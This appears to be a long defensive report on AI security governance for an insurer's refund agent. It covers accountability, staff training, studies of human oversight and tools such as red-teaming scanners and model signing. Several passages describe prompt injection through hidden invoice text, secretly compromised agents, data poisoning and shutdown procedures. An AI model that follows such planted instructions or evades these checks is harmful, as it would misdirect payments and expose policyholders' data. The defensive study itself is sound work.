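CoSAI makes the deploying organisation accountable for detecting shadow AI. In an IANS survey of 113 CISOs, 56% used web filters or similar services to detect and block unauthorised AI sites, 29% regularly reviewed computer or network logs for signs of AI use, and 28% had rules that flag sensitive data leaving through AI tools. A filter on office computers will not stop a handler who photographs a report with a personal phone. Registers of approved tools also go out of date. Although 60% of the CISOs' organisations had one, only 23% periodically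 audited their AI inventory.

CoSAI also recommends criteria for deciding when casual use of a tool has become a business application that needs formal approval, such as the volume of use, the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the task. At the insurer, a handler's prompt for summarising reports would need formal approval once the team relied on it to decide claims.

A quick route for low-risk requests would remove much of the temptation. The security team could promise an answer within five working days and offer an approved tool to use in the meantime. If the team misses the deadline, the request should go to the committee's chair. Approving overdue requests automatically would be faster, but it would let the team avoid reviewing difficult ones.

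### A refund request, from proposal to stop button

Suppose a policyholder has paid a £250 excess, the part of a repair bill that the policy does not cover. The other driver's insurer later accepts blame and repays the money, and a clerk refunds the policyholder by hand. The claims department wants its AI agent to read the other insurer's letter and issue the refund instead.

| Step | Who does it | Decision in this case |
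|---|---|---|
| Propose the change | Head of claims | Up to 40 refunds a day, none above £250 |
| Classify the data | Database team | Letters from outside are untrusted; card numbers are off limits to the agent |
| Set the permissions | Security team writes the rule; database team and contractor apply it | A refund can go only to the card that paid the excess |
| Accept the remaining risk | Head of claims up to £25,000; chief operating officer above that | Refunds on working days only |
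| Stop the agent | Any claims clerk or security analyst on duty | A restart needs both the head of claims and the security team |

The head of claims should make the proposal, rather than the contractor, who earns money by adding functions. It should state what the change would save and how the department would manage if the agent were off for a week.

Classification helps the organisation decide what information the agent can see and keep. The agent doesn't need to see a card number, because the payment system can refund the original card on request. CoSAI also expects the organisation to define which categories of information an agent may keep from one session to the next. The database team might let the agent remember that it has issued a refund, but not the contents of the letter.

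The rule that refunds must go to the original card prevents an attacker from redirecting one by changing an address or a bank account. The security team writes this rule and tests whether the database team and the contractor have applied it, so nobody checks their own work.

Some risk remains, because a dishonest policyholder could forge a letter from the other insurer. The agent could pay out £10,000 a day in 40 refunds of £250. Every working morning, clerks compare refunds with money received, so they would ordinarily catch a fraud before it exceeded £10,000. Over a long weekend, the agent could run for four days and lose £40,000, which is more than the head of claims may accept alone. The head of claims could ask the chief operating officer to accept the higher figure, but restricting refunds to working days is simpler and costs little.

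The head of claims can accept a loss of the insurer's money but cannot waive policyholders' legal rights. If the change exposed more personal data, the legal team would have to review it first, and any disagreement would go to the committee's chair.

Risk acceptance also needs an end date. ISACA's *Five Signs Your Organization Is Underestimating AI Risk at Senior Levels* lists unclear ownership after launch as a warning sign, because companies often rely on approval gates before deployment. The head of claims could accept the refund risk for six months, or until someone changes the model, the tools or the limits.

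CoSAI gives an example with five tiers of intervention for stopping an agent. These include an automated system that handles minor threshold breaches, operations staff who redirect the agent or pause it for review, an "incident commander" who halts it within seconds after a safety violation, and the CISO or another executive, who orders an emergency shutdown. The fastest interventions therefore depend on senior people, who are the least likely to be watching, and an executive can't be reached by telephone within ten seconds. At the insurer, the payment system should enforce the daily cap automatically, and the clerk on duty should be able to stop anything else without asking permission. A false alarm would delay some refunds by a few hours, whereas waiting for permission could let a fraud continue. The people with this power also need to rehearse using it.

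### Who owns AI security in practice

Organisations disagree about who the owner is. ISACA, which sells training and certificates, surveyed more than 3,400 specialists in audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. When it asked who was ultimately responsible for AI, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information officer (CIO) or chief technology officer, and 13% the CISO. Another 20% did not know.

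In the same poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Some auditors who didn't know may work for companies whose operations staff do, so the 56% figure probably overstates how many companies would be slow. But only 12% said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI.

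Ownership also varies with company size. In *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, Hinton (2026) reports on a survey of 514 CISOs by IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search.

| Company revenue | CISOs asked | Most common owner of AI governance | Companies where the CISO owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | CISO (26%) | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | CIO (38%) | 11% |
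| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) | 7% |

Depending on company size, between 15% and 19% of the CISOs said that no single executive was accountable.

In other surveys, the CISO has a much larger role. Splunk's *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era* reports that 96% of the 650 CISOs surveyed are responsible for AI governance and risk management. Splunk, which ran the survey, sells security software. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) found that security teams led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations. It surveyed 300 IT and security professionals in summer 2025, and Google paid for the project and helped write the questions. But Security Magazine cites a report from the AI security company Acuvity in which CIOs led AI security at 29% of companies and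 CISOs at only 14.5%.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Many people can be responsible for part of AI governance, but only one can hold "primary accountability", which is what IANS and Artico asked about. A CISO who reviews every AI project for a CIO could truthfully answer yes to Splunk and name the CIO to IANS. The insurer should therefore ask its own staff who is accountable for the result and, separately, who does the work.

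Security leaders and practitioners also describe governance differently. Bromiley's survey, published in July 2026, covered 536 IT and security practitioners and 57 senior security leaders. Half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk management programme, compared with 36% of the practitioners. Bromiley calls this a real difference in perception because both groups answered an identical question. However, the two groups were sampled separately, and the leaders may work for organisations with better programmes. With only 57 leaders, their figure also has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points.

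A larger survey by the security company Heimdal found a similar result, according to a company announcement on TechRound. Heimdal questioned 1,000 IT professionals in Britain and the United States. Among the Americans, 29% of senior executives believed their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who managed that risk. In Britain the figures were 18% and 11%. This makes chance a less likely explanation for the gap, though Heimdal is a vendor and benefits from worried customers. The SANS Institute (2026) survey had 14 sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and several security companies.

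A survey of 113 CISOs by IANS and Artico in April and May 2026 comes closest to showing whether clear ownership helps (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*). It compared CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who were pessimistic. Among the optimists, 74% worked at companies with clear ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to control the AI security budget (81% to 50%) and to have a fully staffed team (41% to 9%).

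These associations don't establish causes. A wealthy, well-run company might give its CISO a clear mandate, a budget and enough staff, and any of these could explain the optimism. Optimistic CISOs may also describe their employers more favourably. More importantly, the survey measured confidence, and a confident CISO can still suffer a breach. The Cloud Security Alliance's claim that governance is the strongest "predictor" of readiness has similar weaknesses. Among organisations with comprehensive policies, 46% reported early adoption of agents, compared with 12% of those still writing their policies, but a single survey cannot show which came first, and early adoption is not evidence of good security.

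### Time and incentives for the named owners

Interviews give a better picture of what happens after a company names someone. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Most used interviews. The studies covered fairness, transparency, privacy, security and related subjects, with the most detailed findings on fairness testing, explaining models' outputs, and documentation.

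In the earlier studies, this work usually depended on individuals who cared about it. Some employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for problems. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found specialised roles and routine procedures. However, a few studies found that companies in regulated fields such as finance formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. The insurer could make a similar mistake by naming a clerk to review the agent's refunds without reducing the clerk's other work.

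Incentives can help sustain documentation, which takes a lot of labour. When employers did not reward it, people often did it informally or not at all. Deng and colleagues found that some companies have since included good documentation in employees' performance targets, which kept people working on it. Even so, rapid model changes made the documents hard to maintain, and it was often unclear who owned them.

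The insurer could give each owner a fixed number of hours for the job and include that work in the owner's annual review. It could also charge the agent's losses to the claims department, so that the head of claims does not gain from speed while another budget pays for fraud. But a manager whose budget suffers may be slow to report a loss. The insurer could reduce that risk by covering part of any loss the department reports within a day.

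The average interview study in the review had 27 participants, and only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments, so the review cannot show that performance targets improve security. But it does explain why naming an owner in a table is often not enough, which the surveys of executives mostly cannot.

### CoSAI's playbook for large and small firms

CoSAI's implementation playbook spreads the work over about 16 months. In the first 30 days, the organisation lists all its AI systems and suppliers, looks for gaps in responsibility, reviews past incidents and contracts, and adapts the framework to its industry. Over the next 90 days, it sets up a governance committee, adds responsibility tables to supplier contracts, puts controls and training in place, and tests the arrangements in exercises with its suppliers. Over the last 12 months, it regularly reviews and improves the arrangements.

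The committee has an executive sponsor, who is accountable, and five other members who each lead one of CoSAI's layers. The lead for the business and usage layer comes from compliance or legal, so the template has no seat for a business owner such as the head of claims. The insurer should add a seat for the business owner from whichever department's system is under discussion. Otherwise the committee would set limits for refunds without hearing from the person who has to accept the risk.

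CoSAI wants a complete inventory in the first week, which is too soon for a large company. A company with 900 AI uses, like Allianz, would have to document about 180 every working day and would still miss the shadow AI. It would do better to start with the agents that can make payments or disclose records, and list the meeting assistants later.

A small firm can easily compile the inventory, but the rest is too elaborate. At an insurance broker with 30 employees, the committee would take up a fifth of the staff unless one person filled several seats. Rewriting supplier contracts within a month is even less realistic for a customer with so little bargaining power, yet the timetable is the same for firms of every size.

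Cochran's shorter sequence of steps in Bromiley's report suits the broker better. The firm names an owner, lists its AI tools, writes a one-page policy, briefs the staff and reassesses after 90 days. Cochran says this moves most organisations up one stage in SANS's own maturity model within a quarter, but gives no figures. The owner should be a director who can cancel a subscription or stop a payment, since an outside IT contractor would be accountable but lack the authority to do either. CoSAI's advice on tracking departmental spending implies checking company card statements for AI subscriptions, which would take an afternoon and probably reveal tools that nobody had mentioned.

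The short sequence is enough while the broker's tools only draft emails and summarise meetings. The broker also needs the escalation procedure and supplier exercise from CoSAI's second phase before it launches an agent that moves clients' money. A firm with 30 employees can lose its clients' money as quickly as a large insurer can, and it has less money to repay them.

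## Training each role

The insurer now has a named owner for each security duty, but an owner who does not recognise a threat will not guard against it. Suppose the database team sets the AI agent's permissions without knowing that an invoice can contain hidden instructions. The team may reasonably give the agent access to every claim, because a customer could ask about any of them. A day's training might have prevented this mistake. However, it is hard to show that training changes what people do at work, and the best trials, which concern phishing emails, have had discouraging results.

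### What the British code and the AI Act require

The first of the 13 principles in the UK government's voluntary code covers training. It requires organisations to include AI in their security training, keep that content up to date and tailor it to each person's role. They must also require all staff to stay aware of new AI threats and any available remedies, and train developers in secure coding and system design specific to AI. The code recommends, but does not require, sharing updates on threats and remedies through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters.

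The principle applies mainly to developers, deployers and data custodians, so it covers the insurer's head of claims and its buyers only as the deployer's staff. The code does not specify what they should learn, and it does not require a test, so an organisation could arguably comply by giving each department its own slide presentation.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act is binding and applies to ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. It originally required providers and deployers to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since the 2026 amendments, they only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The measures must still take into account what people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

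*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the duty extends to contractors and service providers who operate or use a system on the organisation's behalf. The Act does not require a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer. The Bundesnetzagentur still recommends recording who attended which training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. It suggests teaching in three stages: the basics of data and AI, then the organisation's own systems and legal position, then the needs of each role.

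The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to understand its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Security is only one of those risks, so a course on bias and copyright might satisfy Article 4 without covering prompt injection. The insurer should therefore use the British code for the security content.

### A curriculum with a test for each role

The table shows a proposed curriculum for the insurer and its suppliers. Each test is a work task, because people can pass a quiz on a threat and still overlook it in their jobs.

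| Role | Must be able to | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Find poisoned training data, measure how often attacks succeed and warn deployers | Find forged letters in a training set, then write a one-page warning that the contractor can act on |
| Application developer | Limit each tool, treat outside text as untrusted and keep passwords out of code | Build a claims look-up tool from a request that never mentions security; a tester then asks it for someone else's claim |
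| Security staff | Attack the whole agent, read its logs and stop it | Hijack a practice copy with an invoice, then reconstruct a colleague's attack from the logs |
| Data custodian | Turn a business request into the narrowest permission that works | Answer a request for "access to claims data"; a tester then tries to open a second claim |
| Business owner | Estimate the worst loss and set limits to match | Work out from a list of the agent's tools what a fraudster could take over a long weekend |
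| Buyer | Judge a supplier's evidence | Find the faults in a file containing a red-team report on an old version and a certificate for the wrong service |
| End user on the staff | Check payments, report anything odd and stop the agent | Catch false payments among real ones, and stop the agent within a minute in a drill |

The insurer cannot train the model company's staff, but it can judge them by the warnings they write. It also cannot train policyholders, who are end users too, so it can only warn them.

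The test for application developers follows the design of *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), a study of students who wrote code with an AI assistant. In one task, students wrote a function that runs system commands, and the assistant suggested a setting that can let an attacker add their own commands. The instructions never mentioned security, so the researchers could see whether students checked the code without being told to. A contractor's developer faces much the same situation when the head of claims asks for a look-up tool by Friday.

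For the staff who approve payments, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the staff catch. Asking them how carefully they check would be less useful, because *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that people often stop overseeing an agent properly without realising it.

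At the insurer, the payment system would discard each planted payment after the clerk's decision, so no money leaves. One round proves little about an individual, because a clerk who catches 18 of 20 false payments could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. The insurer would do better to combine results across the team and over several months. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a second sign the insurer could look for, which is that reviewers spend less and less time on each decision while approving as much as before.

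The same work recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that nobody approve output they benefit from. A clerk with a target for claims closed per hour benefits from approving quickly, so the head of claims should drop that target for approvers. Practice without the agent would also keep clerks ready for days when the model company suspends access.

When staff fail a test, they should get another lesson, and the system should change too. If the team misses a third of the planted payments, for example, the head of claims should lower the agent's payment limit until the results improve.

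### What practitioners know about attacks on AI

Early research found little awareness of these attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies. In a 2020 study of 28 organisations by Kumar and colleagues, most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In a 2021 study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, practitioners put functionality first and knew little about threats to security and privacy. Both studies came out before ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of early awareness than of what people know now.

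Kakkad and colleagues then surveyed 12 professionals, whom they recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. They had five hypotheses:

- A background in security, machine learning or privacy affects how much people worry about attacks on AI.
- Professionals learn about these attacks through capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
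- Companies' security policies deal properly with such attacks.
- Non-technical factors, such as ethics and money, affect whether companies adopt defences.
- Technical factors, such as accuracy and speed, also affect this.

The answers were consistent with the last two hypotheses but did not support the second or third. Five of the 12 respondents had encountered a security weakness in a machine-learning project. Seven kept up with new threats, most often through social media, and none mentioned capture-the-flag exercises.

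Kakkad and colleagues' data do not show, as they report, that people with an education in security or privacy, or with experience in security, are more concerned about attacks. They used Fisher's exact test, which should add up the probabilities of the observed result and of every other result at least as unlikely. They calculated only the probability of the observed result, so their p-values are too low. The full test on their published tables gives a p-value of about 0.07 for security education, 0.73 for privacy education and 0.80 for security experience, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only one of the seven participants with a security education called security extremely relevant to machine learning, compared with three of the five without one, which is the opposite of the reported pattern.

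The second half of the study tested a teaching exercise on 15 students, most of them specialists in information security. Although 14 had used capture-the-flag platforms before, only one had learned about attacks on machine learning that way. They had 15 minutes for each of two tasks about a fictional bakery. In the first, they had to feed sentences to a small model until it could sort six test sentences with at least 80% confidence, and 12 students succeeded. In the second, they had to poison the data of the bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake the best-selling cookie for another product, and none succeeded.

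Afterwards, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security, and they were more positive about using such exercises to learn machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues did not test whether the students could better protect a system. All 15 students failed the second task, which is more informative because it suggests that even security students need intermediate steps and more time. An insurer's database team, which has less background in attacks, would need more of both.

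Software developers have gaps in ordinary security too. *Secure coding for web applications* (2025) cites an Open Source Security Foundation finding that 53% of developers had never been trained in secure coding. AI assistants may make this worse. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers. When they used an assistant, they addressed security less consistently and later in the project, when it had to compete with deadlines. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

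### What the phishing trials found

A phishing email tricks its reader into clicking a link, opening a file or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds during 2023. In four of the groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that email. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

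On average, trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After Ho and colleagues adjusted for differences between the emails and other factors, the odds of failing were 9.5% lower. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on the weakest email, a request to reset a password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once. The compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just taken it failed about as often as people who were overdue.

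One reason is that few employees read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of failing than people who had received interactive training without completing one. Those who completed a session may already have been more careful, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because employees who completed a static page did no better afterwards.

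Other field trials were no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial with 14,000 corporate employees, published in 2022, in which trained employees did worse than untrained ones. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that training could make employees overconfident, that rewards did not help, and that training at a quieter time worked as well as training immediately after the mistake. According to Ho and colleagues, emails that only warned of consequences worked as well as the training, so much of the benefit may come from the reminder.

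Smaller studies often report better results, but they measure other things, such as awareness, confidence or user ratings. Rahartomo, Ghaleb and Ghafari (2025), in *Phishing Awareness via Game-Based Learning*, found that their game raised players' awareness by 24% and their confidence by 30%. Higher confidence could be a drawback if it makes people check less. Eighteen testers gave good ratings to *TrainShield* (2026), a program that gives advice at the moment of risk, but its developers had no comparison group and did not measure behaviour.

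The San Diego trial is also limited because it took place at one organisation and counted clicks, although some people who click would stop before entering a password. It did not measure whether trained employees reported suspicious emails sooner. Prompt reporting may be a more useful skill than avoiding clicks, because one report can protect everyone who has not yet opened the message.

### How far the results apply to agents

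Learning to spot suspicious messages helps employees check a phishing email for a strange address or an urgent tone. It is of little use to an insurer's claims clerk when the attack goes through the insurer's own AI agent. If a garage's invoice contains instructions to the agent in white text, the clerk sees only the plausible payment that the agent has prepared.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, add that people who give an agent a task tend to ask whether it is done rather than whether it is safe. In their experiment, 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and saw one of three kinds of warning.

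Among participants who got a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong, counting those who were unsure, and 2.7% could describe the attack. Among those who got an alert that interrupted their work, the figures were 25% and 17.2%. Alerts helped most where checking was easy. They raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. These comparisons need some caution because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another.

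Technical knowledge did not help. With the opening notice, 6.8% of the technical professionals noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Recognising danger in general did not help much either. Participants rated the medical task the most serious, but only 7.3% noticed the attack in it.

The experiment is also the closest to a trial of training on agents. Among participants who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues conclude that organisations should build "security flight simulators", in which staff can safely experience an attack. The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is what participants said just after the experiment. There was no untrained group, and nobody checked how participants behaved later. Many of those who saw the stronger warnings but missed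 the attack trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

Employees will probably engage with AI courses as poorly as staff at UC San Diego Health did with phishing training, since most will still regard security as a distraction from their work. But checking is the job of the clerk who approves payments, and the insurer can set aside time for it, so training might help approvers more than it helped recipients of phishing emails.

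Experts still find it difficult to check an AI system's work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The researchers deliberately made nearly a third of the later suggestions wrong, so the figures do not predict hospital error rates, but they show that experience only partly protects against being misled.

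The approval screen can also cause a trained reviewer to fail. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who checked an agent's list of steps missed small errors with large effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

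A better approval screen may help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested one that shows the combined effect of a pending action and the earlier ones. People using it decided faster and made fewer unsafe approvals than people who saw the same evidence as a log, though the sample was too small to be sure about the approvals. In the case of the redirected cheque, such a screen could show the clerk that the agent had changed the payee's address two days earlier, whereas a course could only teach the clerk to look for such changes. The insurer should therefore fix the screen first and then train clerks to use it.

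### One failure among a hundred

Suppose an attacker targets 100 clerks, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least one clerk fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%. Training that cut each clerk's failure rate to 8%, about twice the relative reduction seen in San Diego, would lower that probability to 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. To lower it to 50%, each clerk's failure rate would have to fall below 0.7%.

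Training reduces the expected number of failures from ten to eight, which helps when each failure causes a separate loss. If every wrongly approved refund costs £250, the insurer saves £500 per attack. But if one failure is enough to expose the whole claims database, the training makes almost no difference.

The permissions on the agent's account determine which of these situations the insurer is in. If a database administrator restricts the account to the claim under discussion, ten failures expose ten claims. The restriction protects every policyholder, including those whose clerk closed the training page without reading it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* also supports putting the effort into design, because the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and filters alone cannot catch them.

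No trial in this evidence tested whether training improves the decisions of people who design systems, so the argument for training them depends on how many people each decision affects. That argument holds even if the course is not very good. If training persuaded the administrator to restrict the account only one time in five, the chance that an attack on the 100 clerks exposes the whole database would fall from nearly 100% to about 80%. Training all the clerks would reduce it far less.

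*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) compared 400 web applications that AI coding tools had written with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph reduced the number of reported security findings by about a third with both tools tested. One trained developer could add such a paragraph to the contractor's standard template, and every later project would use it. The developer would also need to know that requests for security features lead the tools to install outside packages that may have flaws of their own.

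Training is most useful for application developers, data custodians and business owners, whose decisions affect everyone, and for the security staff who test their work. Model developers' decisions affect the most people, but their training is up to the model company. Buyers come next, because they decide what evidence the insurer sees before it signs a contract. Among end users, those who approve payments need regular practice, since each mistake they catch saves money. The rest mainly need to know whom to call and how to stop the agent.

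If the insurer has 200 hours for training, it could give 15 hours each to eight people who design, buy or test the system, three hours each to 20 clerks who approve payments, and 15 minutes each to the other 80. Ready-made security tools could shorten the first group's course.

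## Choosing shared security tools

The contractor's staff cannot tell by reading a model file whether someone has tampered with it, because the file is mostly millions of numbers. The insurer's testers may understand claims fraud but not know how to attack a language model. Shared security tools, which many organisations use in the same form, let a party without specialists do its part of the work and let another party check the result. If the contractor reports that a scan of the post-sorting model found nothing, the insurer can run the same version of the scanner on the same file.

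A tool cannot be accountable for a duty, however. Someone has to install it, set its limits and act on what it finds. The table shows who could do this for the insurer's agent.

| Tool | Who runs it | Who acts on the output | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat catalogue | Contractor and security team, whenever the design changes | The owner of each weak control | Dangers specific to the insurer's own mix of tools |
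| Red-teaming tool | Contractor before each release, insurer's testers before accepting it | Contractor repairs; head of claims lowers limits in the meantime | Attacks outside its collection, and successes it scores wrongly |
| Model signing | Developer signs; whoever loads the model verifies | Contractor rejects the file; security team investigates | Harmful behaviour already in the model when the developer signed it |
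| AI bill of materials | Contractor | Security team, when someone reports a flaw in a component | Components that nobody listed |
| Model-file scanner | Contractor, before loading a file | Contractor | Poisoned behaviour, and files it cannot finish scanning |
| Guardrail, a filter or rule outside the model | Contractor | Security analyst on duty | Attacks that look like ordinary text |
| Sandbox, a sealed environment for running the agent | Cloud company supplies it; contractor configures it | Contractor | Misuse of the connections it allows |
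| Permission gateway, which checks each action before it happens | Contractor, with the head of claims' rules | Claims clerks, for actions it holds back | Fraud within the limits |
| Logging | Contractor, through the cloud company's agent service | Security team | Anything outside the recorded area |

### Threat catalogues

A threat catalogue names and describes known attacks, usually with countermeasures. The American non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that complements ATT&CK, its older catalogue for ordinary computer systems. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. The phase that ended with the April 2026 update added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 countermeasures and over 20 case studies, and expanded coverage of agents. A new filter separates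 mature threats from emerging ones, so a small security team can start with the mature ones.

Security staff can also use ATLAS to decide what to fix first. In February 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) matched incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to entries in the catalogue. It then looked for "chokepoint" techniques that several attacks depend on, because blocking one of these techniques stops all the attacks that need it.

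ATLAS is too detailed for a meeting with the head of claims, but the OWASP list of ten risks is short enough to serve as the agenda. CoSAI (2026) has also developed a risk map for identifying, analysing and mitigating AI security risks, which complements its method for dividing duties. The insurer and its contractor should agree on one catalogue, so that "excessive agency" in a test report means the same thing to both.

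*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". Using a catalogue can become a checkbox exercise too. A team could tick off all ten OWASP risks and still connect the address tool to the payment tool, because no public list describes how this insurer posts its cheques.

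### Red-teaming tools and their scores

An automated red-teaming tool sends test attacks to a model or application and counts how many succeed. Two widely used ones are free. Microsoft maintains PyRIT, whose version 1.1.0 came out on 4 September 2026, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*. NVIDIA and outside volunteers maintain garak, which can test agents and finished applications as well as models. According to NVIDIA's *garak*, the tool aims to "lift the LLM security poverty line", which means helping organisations that cannot afford specialists.

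The insurer's contractor could run either tool in an afternoon. Interpreting the result is harder because the score depends on an evaluator, the component that decides whether each attack succeeded. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested version 0.13.2 of garak on three models and collected about 23,000 pairs of attacks and responses. They scored the responses twice, once with garak's own evaluators, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, and once with a language model as judge.

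The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six categories. Reported success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction for the same model responses. Adding an independent check and replacing weak evaluators raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. These accuracy figures are estimates because another language model supplied most of the reference answers, though people checked its reliability.

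A contract that requires "a garak score below 5%" is incomplete. It should also specify the tool's version, the attacks and the evaluator, and require the contractor to keep the model's raw responses. Anyone who doubts the score can then apply a different evaluator without repeating the attacks.

For an agent, the insurer can avoid part of the problem by checking its actions instead of its replies. If the contractor attacks a practice copy, the practice payment system records whether money moved. This works for payments and database queries, but someone still has to judge whether a chat answer revealed too much.

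### Model signing, step by step

A hash shows whether a file has changed, but an attacker who can replace a model on a website may be able to replace the published hash as well. Signing solves this by tying the hashes to a key or an identity that the attacker does not control. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for such signatures, which engineers from Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and other organisations developed. It works for any type of model:

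1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the model package, including its settings, and lists the files and hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself stays the same.
3. The developer publishes the model and the signature together.
4. The platform computes the hashes again when it loads the model and compares them with the manifest. It also uses the developer's public key or certificate to check the signature. If either check fails, it refuses to load the model.
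5. The deployer records the model's name and version, the signer, the date and the result.

The contractor runs the insurer's post-sorting model, so it performs the platform's step. It must check that the signature belongs to the developer it expects, since an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own valid signature. The insurer's security team keeps the record, so it could check after an incident whether the contractor had loaded the genuine file.

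Developers who do not want to guard a private key for years can use Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service issues a certificate that is tied to the identity of the person or program signing and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The service also records the signature in a transparency log, so an employee cannot secretly release a model in the company's name as long as someone at the company reads the log.

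Model developers have started to adopt signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Sigstore's developers still classed the main software library, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), as an alpha version when they released it that October, so the contractor should test it before relying on it to stop a production system.

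A valid signature proves who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since. The model may still behave unsafely, because a signature, like a plain hash, cannot reveal data poisoning that happened before signing.

The file that a company runs may also differ from the one the developer signed. Many organisations run a quantised model, a compressed copy that stores numbers less precisely so it can run on cheaper hardware, and a third party often makes this copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised model files. None included enough information for an outsider to recreate the compressed files exactly and so confirm that they came from the original model.

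This is largely a problem of missing records. Liu and Tsai took four collections that disclosed most of their inputs, supplied two missing technical details, and recreated seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Without such a check, a signature on the compressed model shows only who compressed it. The contractor could avoid needing this check by verifying the developer's original model and compressing it itself.

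### Bills of materials and file scanners

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a product. The contractor writes it, and the insurer's security team searches it when someone reports a flaw in a component. The two usual formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif notes that both formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. Neither format can therefore confirm a contractor's claim that a model descends from a well-known original.

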